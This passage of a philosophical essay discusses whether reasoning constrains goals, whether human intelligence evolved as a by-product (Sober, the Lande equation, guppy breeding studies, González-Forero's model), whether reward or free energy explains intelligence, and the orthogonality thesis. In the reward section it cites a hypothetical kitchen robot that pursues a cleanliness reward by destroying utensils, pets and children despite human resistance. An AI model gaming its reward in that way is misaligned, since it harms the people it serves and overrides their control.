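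Those who think rationality is coherence reach much the same result for a different reason. The need for coherence leads people to change their goals when two of their attitudes conflict, but a mind with a single goal has little that could conflict. A human who took up counting sand would soon find that it interfered with friendship, comfort and pride, and might well conclude that it was a waste of time. So the fact that people often reason themselves out of odd goals does not show that any good reasoner would. Nor would the kind of deliberation Richardson describes lead a mind whose only goal was counting sand to give it up. It would only make the goal more exact, by settling what counts as a grain and where the beach ends.

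How much Parfit's case adds depends on whether counting sand resembles indifference to Tuesdays. A reasoner that counted every grain except those it met on Tuesdays would draw a similarly arbitrary line. Counting every grain is pointless by human standards, but it is harder to find an arbitrary distinction in it. A critic would have to argue directly that grains of sand are not worth counting, and so would need a value-based theory.

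On such a theory, the sand-counter has reason to do something else, but it may not do it. It would first have to discover what is valuable and then act on the discovery. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, philosophers who believe in independent facts about reasons can easily make sense of people who fail to do what they think they ought, but have more trouble explaining how a belief about such facts leads to an intention. Some of them could therefore accept a reasoner that knew its goal was worthless and went on counting. Others would say that a perfect reasoner, by definition, does what it recognises it has most reason to do. "Perfect" then includes terminal rationality, and the conclusion no longer applies to a mind that is only superb at prediction and planning. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom discusses in relation to both Hume and Parfit, is about minds of this second kind. Expressivists,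 who hold that "I ought to" expresses a plan or attitude rather than describing a fact, would expect a simpler outcome. The reasoner would sincerely judge that it ought to count sand, because that is what it plans to do.

Kantians expect the greatest change, because Kant believed that there are ends everyone ought to have, including the happiness of others. A fully rational sand-counter would therefore at least have to interrupt its work to help people, but only if it had a will in Kant's sense. On Korsgaard's view, a machine or animal that counted sand without ever judging that it was justified in doing so would have no commitments to meet, so she could consider it extremely capable but not irrational.

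## Did evolution select for intelligence, or was it a by-product?

The dispute about ends concerns any possible reasoner, but human intelligence evolved, so biologists can ask why. Over about four million years, the brains of human ancestors tripled in size. The usual explanation is that intelligence helped individuals leave more offspring, which would make it an instrument of survival and reproduction. Intelligence may instead have spread as a by-product, because it was linked to some other trait that selection favoured.

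### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Natural selection spreads heritable variations that help organisms survive and reproduce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains. But a trait can also become common without helping. To allow for this, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished in 1984 between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. As Sober (2008) restates the distinction in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

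Sober illustrates the distinction with a sorting toy. Someone shakes a mixture of marbles over a filter with round holes. The round marbles happen to be red, and the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles fall through, so there is selection of red marbles. But they fall through because of their shape, and a round green marble would have too, so the selection is for roundness.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that when two traits always occur together, nature contains no fact about which one selection was for. He thought only an agent who deliberately chose one trait, or a law about which is fitter, could create such a fact. There is no such agent, and he saw no prospect of such laws, since the world is full of both large and small creatures. Sober answers that a trait can be the cause without anyone choosing it, and that laws become available once biologists specify the environment.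 In R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios, for example, if mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, there is selection for producing equal numbers of each over producing more daughters. Sober's argument is stronger, because Fodor himself grants that the sorting toy's mechanism settles what it sorts for. It can still be very hard to discover which trait was the cause when the two always occurred together.

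In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin named evolutionary by-products "spandrels", after the tapering triangular spaces that form between rounded arches when a dome rests on them. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the arches around them. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of making a similar mistake when they found a use for a trait and assumed that selection had produced it for that use. The usefulness of intelligence today does not show why it spread, since a trait that began as a by-product can also be useful.

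### The Lande equation

The Lande equation, named after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande, makes the idea of a by-product exact. It gives the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ lists the trait averages, and Δz̄ lists how much each changes. The selection gradient, β, lists how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances, which measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and covariances, which measure how far the genes that raise one trait also tend to raise another.

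González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, illustrate the standard theory with two traits that each have a variance of 1 and share a covariance of 0.5. Suppose that the first trait is brain size, with a selection gradient of 0, and that the second is egg production, with a gradient of 0.4. The changes in one generation are then:

Brain size: (1 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

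Egg production: (0.5 × 0) + (1 × 0.4) = 0.4

Average brain size rises half as fast as egg production, even though a larger brain has no benefit. If G and β stay the same for ten generations, brain size rises by 2, which is two standard deviations of its heritable variation. This is selection of large brains without selection for them. If the covariance were 0, brain size would not change.

A by-product can spread even when it is harmful. If large brains are harmful enough that the gradient for brain size is −0.1, the change is (1 × −0.1) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1, and brains still grow. Growth stops only when the gradient reaches −0.2. But in the standard theory, a harmful by-product is usually temporary. Because the two traits are only partly correlated, some genes raise egg production without enlarging the brain, and by favoring these genes, selection can eventually return brain size to its best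 value.

The gradient measures a trait's effect on fitness while the other traits in the analysis stay fixed. Suppose that larger brains help animals only by getting them more food. If the analysis includes food intake, the gradient for brain size will be zero, even though larger brains cause animals to leave more offspring. There can therefore be selection for a trait, in Sober's sense, even when its gradient is zero.

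### What large brains cost, and what they might have been good for

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses estimates from empirical data that maintaining a kilogram of brain tissue takes 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of most of the rest of the body. At that rate, a brain of 1.3 kilograms uses roughly 270 kilocalories a day. According to the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, human ancestors could supply this energy because the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, became smaller.

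Because large brains take so many resources to grow and maintain, many biologists infer that thinking must have brought enough benefit to make up for them. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations*, for example, describes the resources used in brain growth as justified only when there is enough selection for cognitive abilities and other brain functions. The two-trait calculation shows that this inference has a gap, because the benefit that offsets a large brain's demands could come from a correlated trait. But the more resources the brain needs, the larger that other benefit has to be.

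Hypotheses about why thinking might have been an advantage fall into several groups. Ecological hypotheses hold that it helped with getting food, such as by remembering where fruit ripens, digging up tubers or coping with a changeable climate. Social hypotheses, which owe much to a 1976 essay by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, hold that it helped in dealing with other members of the group. An individual who can outwit rivals and keep allies does well, but if her descendants inherit her cleverness, everyone else faces cleverer rivals, and an arms race may follow. Some versions stress cooperation instead. Cultural hypotheses emphasize learning from others, which becomes more useful as a group accumulates knowledge.

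The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2000 that sexual selection also played a large part. If people preferred witty, eloquent and inventive partners, displays of intelligence could have spread as the peacock's tail did. The brain's heavy demands on the body would then be part of the explanation, because only a healthy individual could develop and maintain a good one. The comparison with peacocks doesn't explain why women are as intelligent as men, since peahens lack the tail. Miller answers that in humans both sexes are choosy.

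Researchers usually test such hypotheses by comparing species to see whether brain size correlates with diet, group size or some other measure. The results conflict. Among the studies that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite, one from 2017 found that diet, but not sociality, predicts brain size in primates, while one from 2023 found effects of both. They also point out that a correlation with group size would not show that living in groups enlarged the brain, because brains might have grown for another reason and then made larger groups possible. Comparisons between other primates also cannot settle what happened in the human lineage, which may have had its own causes.

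### Breeding guppies for brain size

In a breeding experiment, researchers know which trait they selected for. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred Trinidadian guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, a later study of the same fish, describes the procedure. The researchers let three populations of 75 pairs breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. Offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size founded one line, and offspring of the quarter with the smallest founded another. After two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males.

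Kotrschal's team then trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols on it. When the researchers showed the cards without food, the large-brained females more often swam to the correct side first (P = 0.006, meaning a difference this large would occur about six times in a thousand if brain size had no effect). They also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. In later work on the same breeding lines, large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks and did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

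The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test had measured learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained fish might simply have preferred one number of symbols. Kotrschal's team replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that the fish got food only in the trials, so all of them must have eaten there. The team had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference (P = 0.192). A direct comparison of trained with untrained fish would have been stronger evidence. But *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained males also did better at a quite different task, learning the way through a maze to reach females.

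Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, gave the fish a harder problem. They taught 96 females that food lay under a disc of one colour, red or yellow, and then switched the rewarded colour ten times. An animal that grasps the rule "when the food moves, try the other colour" should recover faster with each switch. The large-brained fish learned each new arrangement faster than the others. They also made more errors on the first trial after a switch, which suggests that they remembered the old arrangement better. But neither group recovered faster over successive switches, and by the last day of testing after the final switch, the large-brained fish chose correctly only 68% of the time, against 63% for the others. A larger brain helped the fish learn particular associations but did not help them learn how to learn, a more general skill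 that is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

Under Sober's distinction, better learning was itself a by-product in these experiments, because the researchers selected for brain size and not for learning. Other traits changed too. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes a change in males' sexual traits, and Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, found that large-brained fish had more proactive personalities. The experiments establish that having a larger brain improves learning in guppies but also has drawbacks. They do not show which of these linked traits drove the growth of brains in the wild.

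Species may also differ in what they give up for a larger brain. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello herself was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals. According to Wilcox in *Expensive Organs*, comparisons among primates do not support a trade-off between gut and brain.

### A model in which the human brain is a by-product

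González-Forero has simulated the evolution of human ancestors. Each female spends energy on growing and maintaining her brain, her ovarian follicles (the sacs that release eggs) and the rest of her body. Her genes control how she divides the energy for growth among these at each age. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. She may work alone against the environment, work with a partner, compete with another individual, or team up with a partner to compete with another pair.

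A version of the model published in 2018 assumed that evolution had reached a stable endpoint, and searched for the division of energy that maximised lifetime reproduction. Human-sized brains and bodies evolved when the challenges females faced were 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups. Further learning also had to keep benefiting individuals who were already skilled, as it might where a culture has accumulated plenty to learn. Competition between individuals set off arms races, but brains use so much energy that these races did not lead to stable brains of human size. Cooperation made brains smaller, because partners could rely on each other's skills. Under the model's assumptions, these results favour the ecological and cultural hypotheses over the social ones.

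The 2024 version follows evolution step by step, as adult brains evolve from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, and separates selection gradients from genetic covariances. Only follicle count has a positive gradient, while the gradients for brain size and skill are zero throughout. Larger brains evolve because the genes that enlarge them also increase the number of follicles later in life. A harder environment and better returns on learning enlarge the brain by changing this covariance, without changing the direction of selection. The by-product also persists in this framework, whereas in the standard theory it would usually be temporary. It persists because the rules of development allow heritable variation only along a certain path, and evolution stops at the point of highest fitness on that path even if selection would favour a point off it. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that the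 human brain is a spandrel in the model.

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "direct". The model assumes a constant chance of survival and makes fertility proportional to follicle count, so no other trait could have had a direct selection gradient above zero, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge. But skill affects fertility indirectly, by providing energy for growth, including the growth of follicles. When González-Forero calculates total selection, which includes such indirect effects, it favours larger brains early in the simulation and greater skill throughout. By Sober's causal definition, there is then selection for skill, because a simulated female who lost her skills would obtain less energy and have less available to grow follicles.

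González-Forero sets total selection aside because it combines the effects of selection with those of development, and in his simulations only development differs between the small-brained and large-brained outcomes. That is a good reason to separate the two when explaining why brains grew in one lineage and not in another, but it does not make intelligence causally irrelevant, as colour is in Sober's toy. The disagreement arises partly because, as *The natures of selection* argues against Sober, there is no principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributing to fitness.

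The model's match to human history is also uncertain. González-Forero and his colleagues searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced the known adult brain and body sizes, so the match to those sizes is not an independent test. They also adjusted several other parameters by hand to fit human growth. Some of the simulated histories are implausible: the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams, and that of *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches full size far earlier than the fossils indicate. By contrast, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) finds that brain size increased within individual species and that the increase accelerated in more recent lineages.

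An earlier study by other researchers concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the expansion, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant. Each side's assumptions therefore rule out the other's explanation. Many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, which is some evidence for the genetic correlation between brain size and fertility that the by-product account needs. However, this overlap does not show which of the two selection favoured. KLI, the Austrian institute where González-Forero works, says that confirming the by-product claim would require at least comparing it with models that include selection for cognition.

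### Why animals pursue proxies

Natural selection gave animals internal mechanisms that steer them away from harm, rather than the goal of having as many descendants as possible. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell called such a mechanism a vicarious selector, because it rejects a harmful action before natural selection can eliminate the animal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), which uses Campbell's account in an argument about the values of AI systems, gives the example of a bitter, poisonous berry. Without a vicarious selector, natural selection could make a lineage avoid the berry only by killing the animals that ate it. An animal that dislikes bitterness spits the berry out and survives.

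A vicarious selector is useful because it responds to something the animal can detect, whereas the long-term effects on its descendants appear only after it dies. An animal can taste bitterness immediately, and bitterness used to accompany poison often enough that avoiding it helped animals survive. Bitterness is an imperfect proxy, because some bitter plants are harmless and some poisons have no taste.

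The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a similar point by describing organisms as executors of adaptations, not maximisers of fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because of its effects in past generations. Animals run the mechanisms they inherit, whether or not those mechanisms still have the same effects. A liking for sweetness led people's ancestors to ripe fruit, which was a good source of energy and hard to eat in dangerous amounts. Sweet drinks trigger the same liking, and people still enjoy them after learning that they damage health. Some people prefer artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the liking but provide almost none of the energy that made it useful.

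Contraception shows the gap between people's desires and reproductive fitness even more clearly. For most of human history, a desire for sex and affection towards babies were enough to produce children without a separate desire for descendants. A couple who use contraception satisfy their desire for sex while preventing the reproduction that explains why people have it. They know what they are doing, so they are not making the kind of mistake about means that Hume described. Contraception also takes intelligence, because somebody had to understand conception well enough to prevent it, so better reasoning served the desire for sex at the expense of fitness.

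Some people may use contraception to have fewer children and provide for them better, which might increase the number of their grandchildren. That may explain some family planning, but not why some people decide to have no children, or why men generally have little interest in donating sperm as often as clinics will allow. Heylighen describes organisms as having an inherent value system aimed at maximising fitness. This is a reasonable summary of why their likes and dislikes evolved, but it would be a poor guide to what people eat when sweets are easy to get.

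### Why neither function nor origin fixes what an animal wants

Intelligence probably spread at least partly because of what it enabled animals to do. Learning ability can be inherited, and in guppies it improves with brain size, though larger brains also have measurable disadvantages. Biologists do not know whether foraging, social life, culture or courtship mattered most in the evolution of human intelligence. But even in the model that treats the brain as a by-product, large brains evolve because skill helps individuals obtain energy. Nothing in this evidence suggests that selection favoured intelligence regardless of its effects.

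Some philosophers have hoped to work out what an animal's mental states represent from its evolutionary history. On their view, a mental state represents whatever selection favoured it for detecting. A frog flicks its tongue at any small dark thing that moves, and its ancestors survived because such things were usually flies. The frog's state might then represent flies, food or small dark moving things, since all of these usually occurred together where its ancestors lived. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, reports that the most common way of choosing between these candidates appeals to Sober's distinction between "selection for" and "selection of", and that this appeal has been seriously criticised. Even if the appeal worked, it would show only what the frog's state represents. An account of what the frog wants would also have to consider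 how it behaves when small dark moving things aren't food, for instance whether it keeps snapping at pellets that never feed it.

Because people can plan, what they want can differ much more from what their intelligence evolved to do. Even if human brains grew larger because clever foragers ate better, a woman can use her brain to plan a hunger strike. Her reasons for refusing food would be the same if her ancestors' brains had grown larger only because brain size was genetically linked to fertility.

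## Can one quantity, such as reward, explain all of intelligence?

Biologists can describe natural selection as favouring one quantity, reproductive fitness, but the animals it produced want food, warmth, company and much else. Some researchers think a single quantity could still explain why those animals are intelligent and how machines might become intelligent. The best-known candidate is reward. If reward explains every mental ability, then all of intelligence is an instrument of one objective.

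### From one reward to many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities serve "the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". Their framework is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent receives a numerical reward with each observation and aims to maximise the total. Silver and colleagues use "reward" more broadly than engineers do when training a system. A squirrel's reward, for example, might be relief from hunger.

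To keep its hunger low, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. It therefore needs perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence. None of these abilities requires a separate goal, because a squirrel without one of them would go hungrier. Silver and colleagues think this single goal explains more than a theory with a separate objective for each ability. Such a theory might define perception as telling crocodiles from logs, but it would not explain why an animal needs to tell them apart.

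This argument depends heavily on the environment. A caged squirrel with a bowl that is always full has the same reward and needs almost none of these abilities. In a rich enough environment, even a trivial reward might require many abilities. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a company. They conclude that the choice of reward may matter little to whether intelligence develops.

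"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as its main evidence. AlphaZero's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step. Nobody gave it separate objectives for openings or tactics, yet it discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead. The same method produced different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe. This supports the claim that one reward can produce many abilities, but only within board games, and AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules and a search procedure.

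*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) disputes the inference using another of Silver's examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues say the robot would need to understand utensils and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the children. He is right that a reward does not determine which abilities an agent will need. But the robot would need considerable intelligence to do this against human resistance, so his example does not refute the more general claim.

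Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments would in practice become generally intelligent. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They doubt that prediction alone is enough, because a system that only predicts has no principle for choosing actions. Large language models have since acquired many abilities by predicting text, before any training with rewards. Reward maximisation is therefore not the only way to produce those abilities, although a defender of the conjecture can say that reward still explains why they are worth having.

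### The older hypothesis about goals

Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Reward is enough* is about which abilities an agent develops when it pursues one such goal. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become intelligent even if some human purposes cannot be expressed as a reward, and agents might fail to develop the abilities even if every purpose can. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists Sutton's hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field.

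*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out when the hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over those sequences. It proves that a reward can represent the goal exactly when the preferences meet five conditions.

Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy fails this condition. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate. Independence requires that mixing the same alternative into both options, with the same probability, never changes a preference. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss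 between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires that, if she ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes her indifferent between a banana for certain and a toss between the apple and the chocolate.

These four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that they allow a single number, utility, to represent a person's preferences. An agent's reward at each step could then be the change in the utility of its whole history. But calculating that change could require a complete memory of the past, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It says that if the same experience comes before two possible futures, it multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on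 that experience. With this condition, a reward can depend on the latest experience alone:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here u is utility, t is the first experience, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for t and γ(t) is the factor. Suppose that two futures have utilities of 10 and 6, and that each follows a train journey with a reward of 2 and a factor of 0.5. With the journey included, their utilities are 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, so the difference between them has halved from 4 to 2. A factor of 1 would have kept the difference at 4 and a factor of 0 would have removed it, but no allowed factor could have reversed their order.

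### A task that no such reward can express

The fifth condition is easy to break. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward that depends only on the robot's position and its present move can make the four acceptable ways of behaving better than all the others. A robot that has been moving up should not turn left, but it would get the same reward for doing so as a robot in the same position that has been moving left all along.

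In a smaller task of the same kind, a robot passes through two rooms and must turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Let the rewards be *a* for left and *b* for right in the first room, and *c* for left and *d* for right in the second. The acceptable routes earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, while the unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair of totals adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so whatever rewards the designer picks, the acceptable routes cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

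Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. A simple remedy is to include a record of the robot's first turn in its state, so that the designer can reward the second turn for being different. The result therefore applies only to rewards that ignore the past.

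### Several objectives and one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that a single number cannot always represent the balance. Silver and colleagues had said that a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but weighted sums are known to exclude some compromises. Suppose an automated taxi can drive in three ways. Cautious driving scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, fast driving scores 0 and 10, and moderate driving scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, moderate driving always totals 4, and one of the other two always totals at least 5. No choice of weights selects moderate driving, although many passengers would prefer it.

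A different formula can select moderate driving. If the taxi's overall score is the lower of its two scores, moderate driving gets 4 and the others get 0. The overall score is still a single number, but the taxi needs running totals of safety and speed to calculate it, not just its latest experience. So this example, like the task with two rooms, is more an argument against rewards based only on the latest experience than against using a single number.

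Absolute priorities are harder to accommodate. Suppose a passenger will not accept any extra risk of death to save any amount of time. No single number can represent this ranking when risk and time can vary continuously. The ranking breaks the continuity condition because even the slightest chance of a fatal trip makes a gamble worse than a slow and safe one, so there is no break-even point. Bowling and colleagues show that strict limits on an average, such as a cap on expected harm, can break independence as well. Whether this refutes the reward hypothesis depends on whether people really have such goals. Most people accept a slight risk of a crash to save an hour's walk, so their priorities are probably less absolute than they sound. An engineer might still want a machine with an absolute priority, and then the objection applies.

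Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal's drives work on different timescales, since it must respond to pain at once while hunger can wait. Much of the brain's dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, so a fully expected meal releases little, which counts against treating dopamine as one general reward signal. A region at the front of the brain does seem to compare different things on a common scale, but their relative values change, since a hungry animal values food more.

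The changing exchange rate is weaker evidence than Vamplew and colleagues suggest. Silver and colleagues count an animal's body as part of its environment, so a reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. A single reward could give ten points for a meal when the animal is hungry and one point when it is full. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one overall reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did under natural selection. They reply that engineers would find it easier to build in several objectives from the start. That is sensible advice about design, but they have then given up part of the claim that one reward could not explain the abilities.

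### The risk of explaining everything

The more freely a theorist can choose the reward, the fewer behaviours the theory rules out. If a man walks in circles until he collapses, a theorist can say that he maximised a reward of 1 for every step he took and 0 for anything else he might have done, but this doesn't explain why he did it.

Silver and colleagues accept that some reward can be found to fit any behaviour, but say that their hypothesis is much stronger. They claim that agents develop abilities by maximising rewards that weren't designed to produce them, as when an agent rewarded only for reducing hunger develops memory. This gives the hypothesis real content, because it would be supported if agents rewarded for collecting pebbles in a rich environment learned to plan and communicate. But failures would be hard to count against it, because Silver and colleagues define a good agent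 as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They could always attribute a failure to the algorithm or to an environment that was too simple.

According to TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Silver and colleagues report cases that fit their hypothesis without considering other explanations, and overlook assumptions built into their systems. The criticism seems fair for their squirrel example, in which they imagine what abilities a squirrel would need to satisfy its hunger. As they point out, a squirrel that maximised its number of descendants, or its lifespan, would need the same abilities. They take this as a sign that the hypothesis is robust, but it also means that the abilities are no evidence about which of these quantities the squirrel maximises.

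### Free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a rival account in which living things keep a quantity low instead of making one high. The quantity is variational free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

In this formula, *o* is what an organism senses and *s* stands for the hidden causes of its sensations. The organism has a model, *p*, which assigns probabilities to both, and a set of current beliefs about the causes, *q*. The first term, called surprise, is large when the model gives the sensation a low probability. The second measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best ones it could hold, given its model and what it senses. This term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

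Suppose a lizard's model gives warm skin a probability of 0.9 and cold skin a probability of 0.1. Feeling cold then has a surprise of about 2.3, and feeling warm about 0.1. If a cold lizard is wrong about why it feels cold, it can reduce its free energy to 2.3 by correcting its beliefs, which is Friston's account of perception. To reduce it further, the lizard has to change what it feels, for example by moving into the sun, which is his account of action. The model represents the lizard's preference for warmth as an expectation of being warm.

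Critics object that the best way to avoid surprise would be to stay in a dark, silent room. Friston and his colleagues reply that an animal expects food and activity, so a dark room would soon surprise it. This reply answers the objection but makes the principle harder to test, because a theorist can explain an animal's behaviour by attributing the right expectations to it, much as one can always find a reward for the man who walks in circles. Friston accepts that nobody could falsify the principle. He compares it with the principle of stationary action in physics, a general mathematical statement that researchers use to build models of particular systems. Those models can fail, but if a model of the lizard did, that would count against its assumptions about the lizard, not against the principle.

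Silver and colleagues object that free energy (which they describe as something to maximise, though in Friston's principle agents minimise it) does not yield an intelligence that people could direct towards many different goals. This objection seems hasty, since a modeller can give an agent a goal by making it expect to achieve it. But then the expectations specify the goal, as the reward does in Silver's account, and free energy does not explain why the agent has that goal rather than another.

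### Keeping futures open

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from a tendency to keep as many futures open as possible. They expressed the tendency as a force:

Force at X₀ = T × ∇S(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

X₀ is the present state of a system, and τ is how far into the future the calculation extends. S is the entropy of the paths the system could follow in that time, and it is high when there are many likely paths. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force.

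For example, suppose a particle moves one cell left or right at each step along a row of five cells with a wall at each end, and τ is two steps. From an end cell it can follow two paths, from the next cell three, and from the middle four. If all the paths from a cell are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of their number, about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle.

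Wissner-Gross and Freer found the same result in a simulated box. In their other simulations, the force produced outcomes that no one had programmed as goals. It made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. It also made a disc use a second disc to free a third from a tube, and made two discs together pull down an object that neither had been able to reach.

The demonstrations are striking but narrow. Calculating the force requires simulating what could happen next, which already supplies much of the prediction that intelligence is supposed to provide. The physicist Hilbert Kappen argued that in a version with discrete time steps, the force disappears whenever random disturbances are the same in every state. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that animals and people often give up options to get what they want. An ape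 takes a grape rather than keep its options open, and people who marry deliberately rule out other futures. Open options are useful to an agent with many possible goals, but a preference for having options gives the agent no basis for choosing which option to use.

### What intelligence is good for and what an agent wants

If one of these accounts is correct and all the abilities of intelligent animals raise a single quantity, biologists would know what intelligence is good for, but not what any animal is trying to do. The cart in the simulation balances its pole without wanting to keep its options open, or wanting anything else, because the force that moves it is calculated outside it.

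Reinforcement learning researchers also allow for this gap. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's goals from its designer's, and Silver and colleagues note that an agent's internal reward can differ from the goal it was meant to serve. Abel and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether rewards can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. According to Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton took a more relaxed view of goals in 2016, holding that a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to think of it that way. On this view, a squirrel could have the goal of reducing its hunger without representing that goal anywhere in its brain. But an observer might still find that a different goal better predicts the squirrel's behaviour.

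The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone, on liquid food, in cages where they could not dig. When he later gave them nuts, they scratched at the bare floor as if digging, pushed the nuts down with their noses and made the motions of covering them with soil. Squirrels have this habit because buried nuts feed them through the winter in the wild. But these squirrels had never been through a winter, and their efforts hid nothing. An observer who expected them to do whatever would best reduce their hunger would have predicted their behaviour badly.

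## Can any level of intelligence serve any goal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence would place almost no limit on what an agent could want. Squirrels bury nuts because burying food helped their ancestors survive, but a mind with a different history might have entirely different goals. Bostrom, who formulated the thesis, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. An unintelligent agent and a highly intelligent one could both want only to count grains of sand, while another equally intelligent agent could want to cure diseases.

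Bostrom allows that a few combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible, such as a very simple system with complex motives or a brilliant mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked the goal. He therefore excludes unworkably complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. These exclusions matter little, because people who doubt the thesis are rarely thinking of such goals.

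### Possible, easy and likely

The most modest version of the thesis is about logical possibility. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes it as the claim that, for any achievable goal, there is a possible extremely intelligent agent that pursues it. A single workable design proves the claim for a particular goal, even if most designs could not have that goal. To refute the claim, a critic must show that no design would work for some achievable goal.

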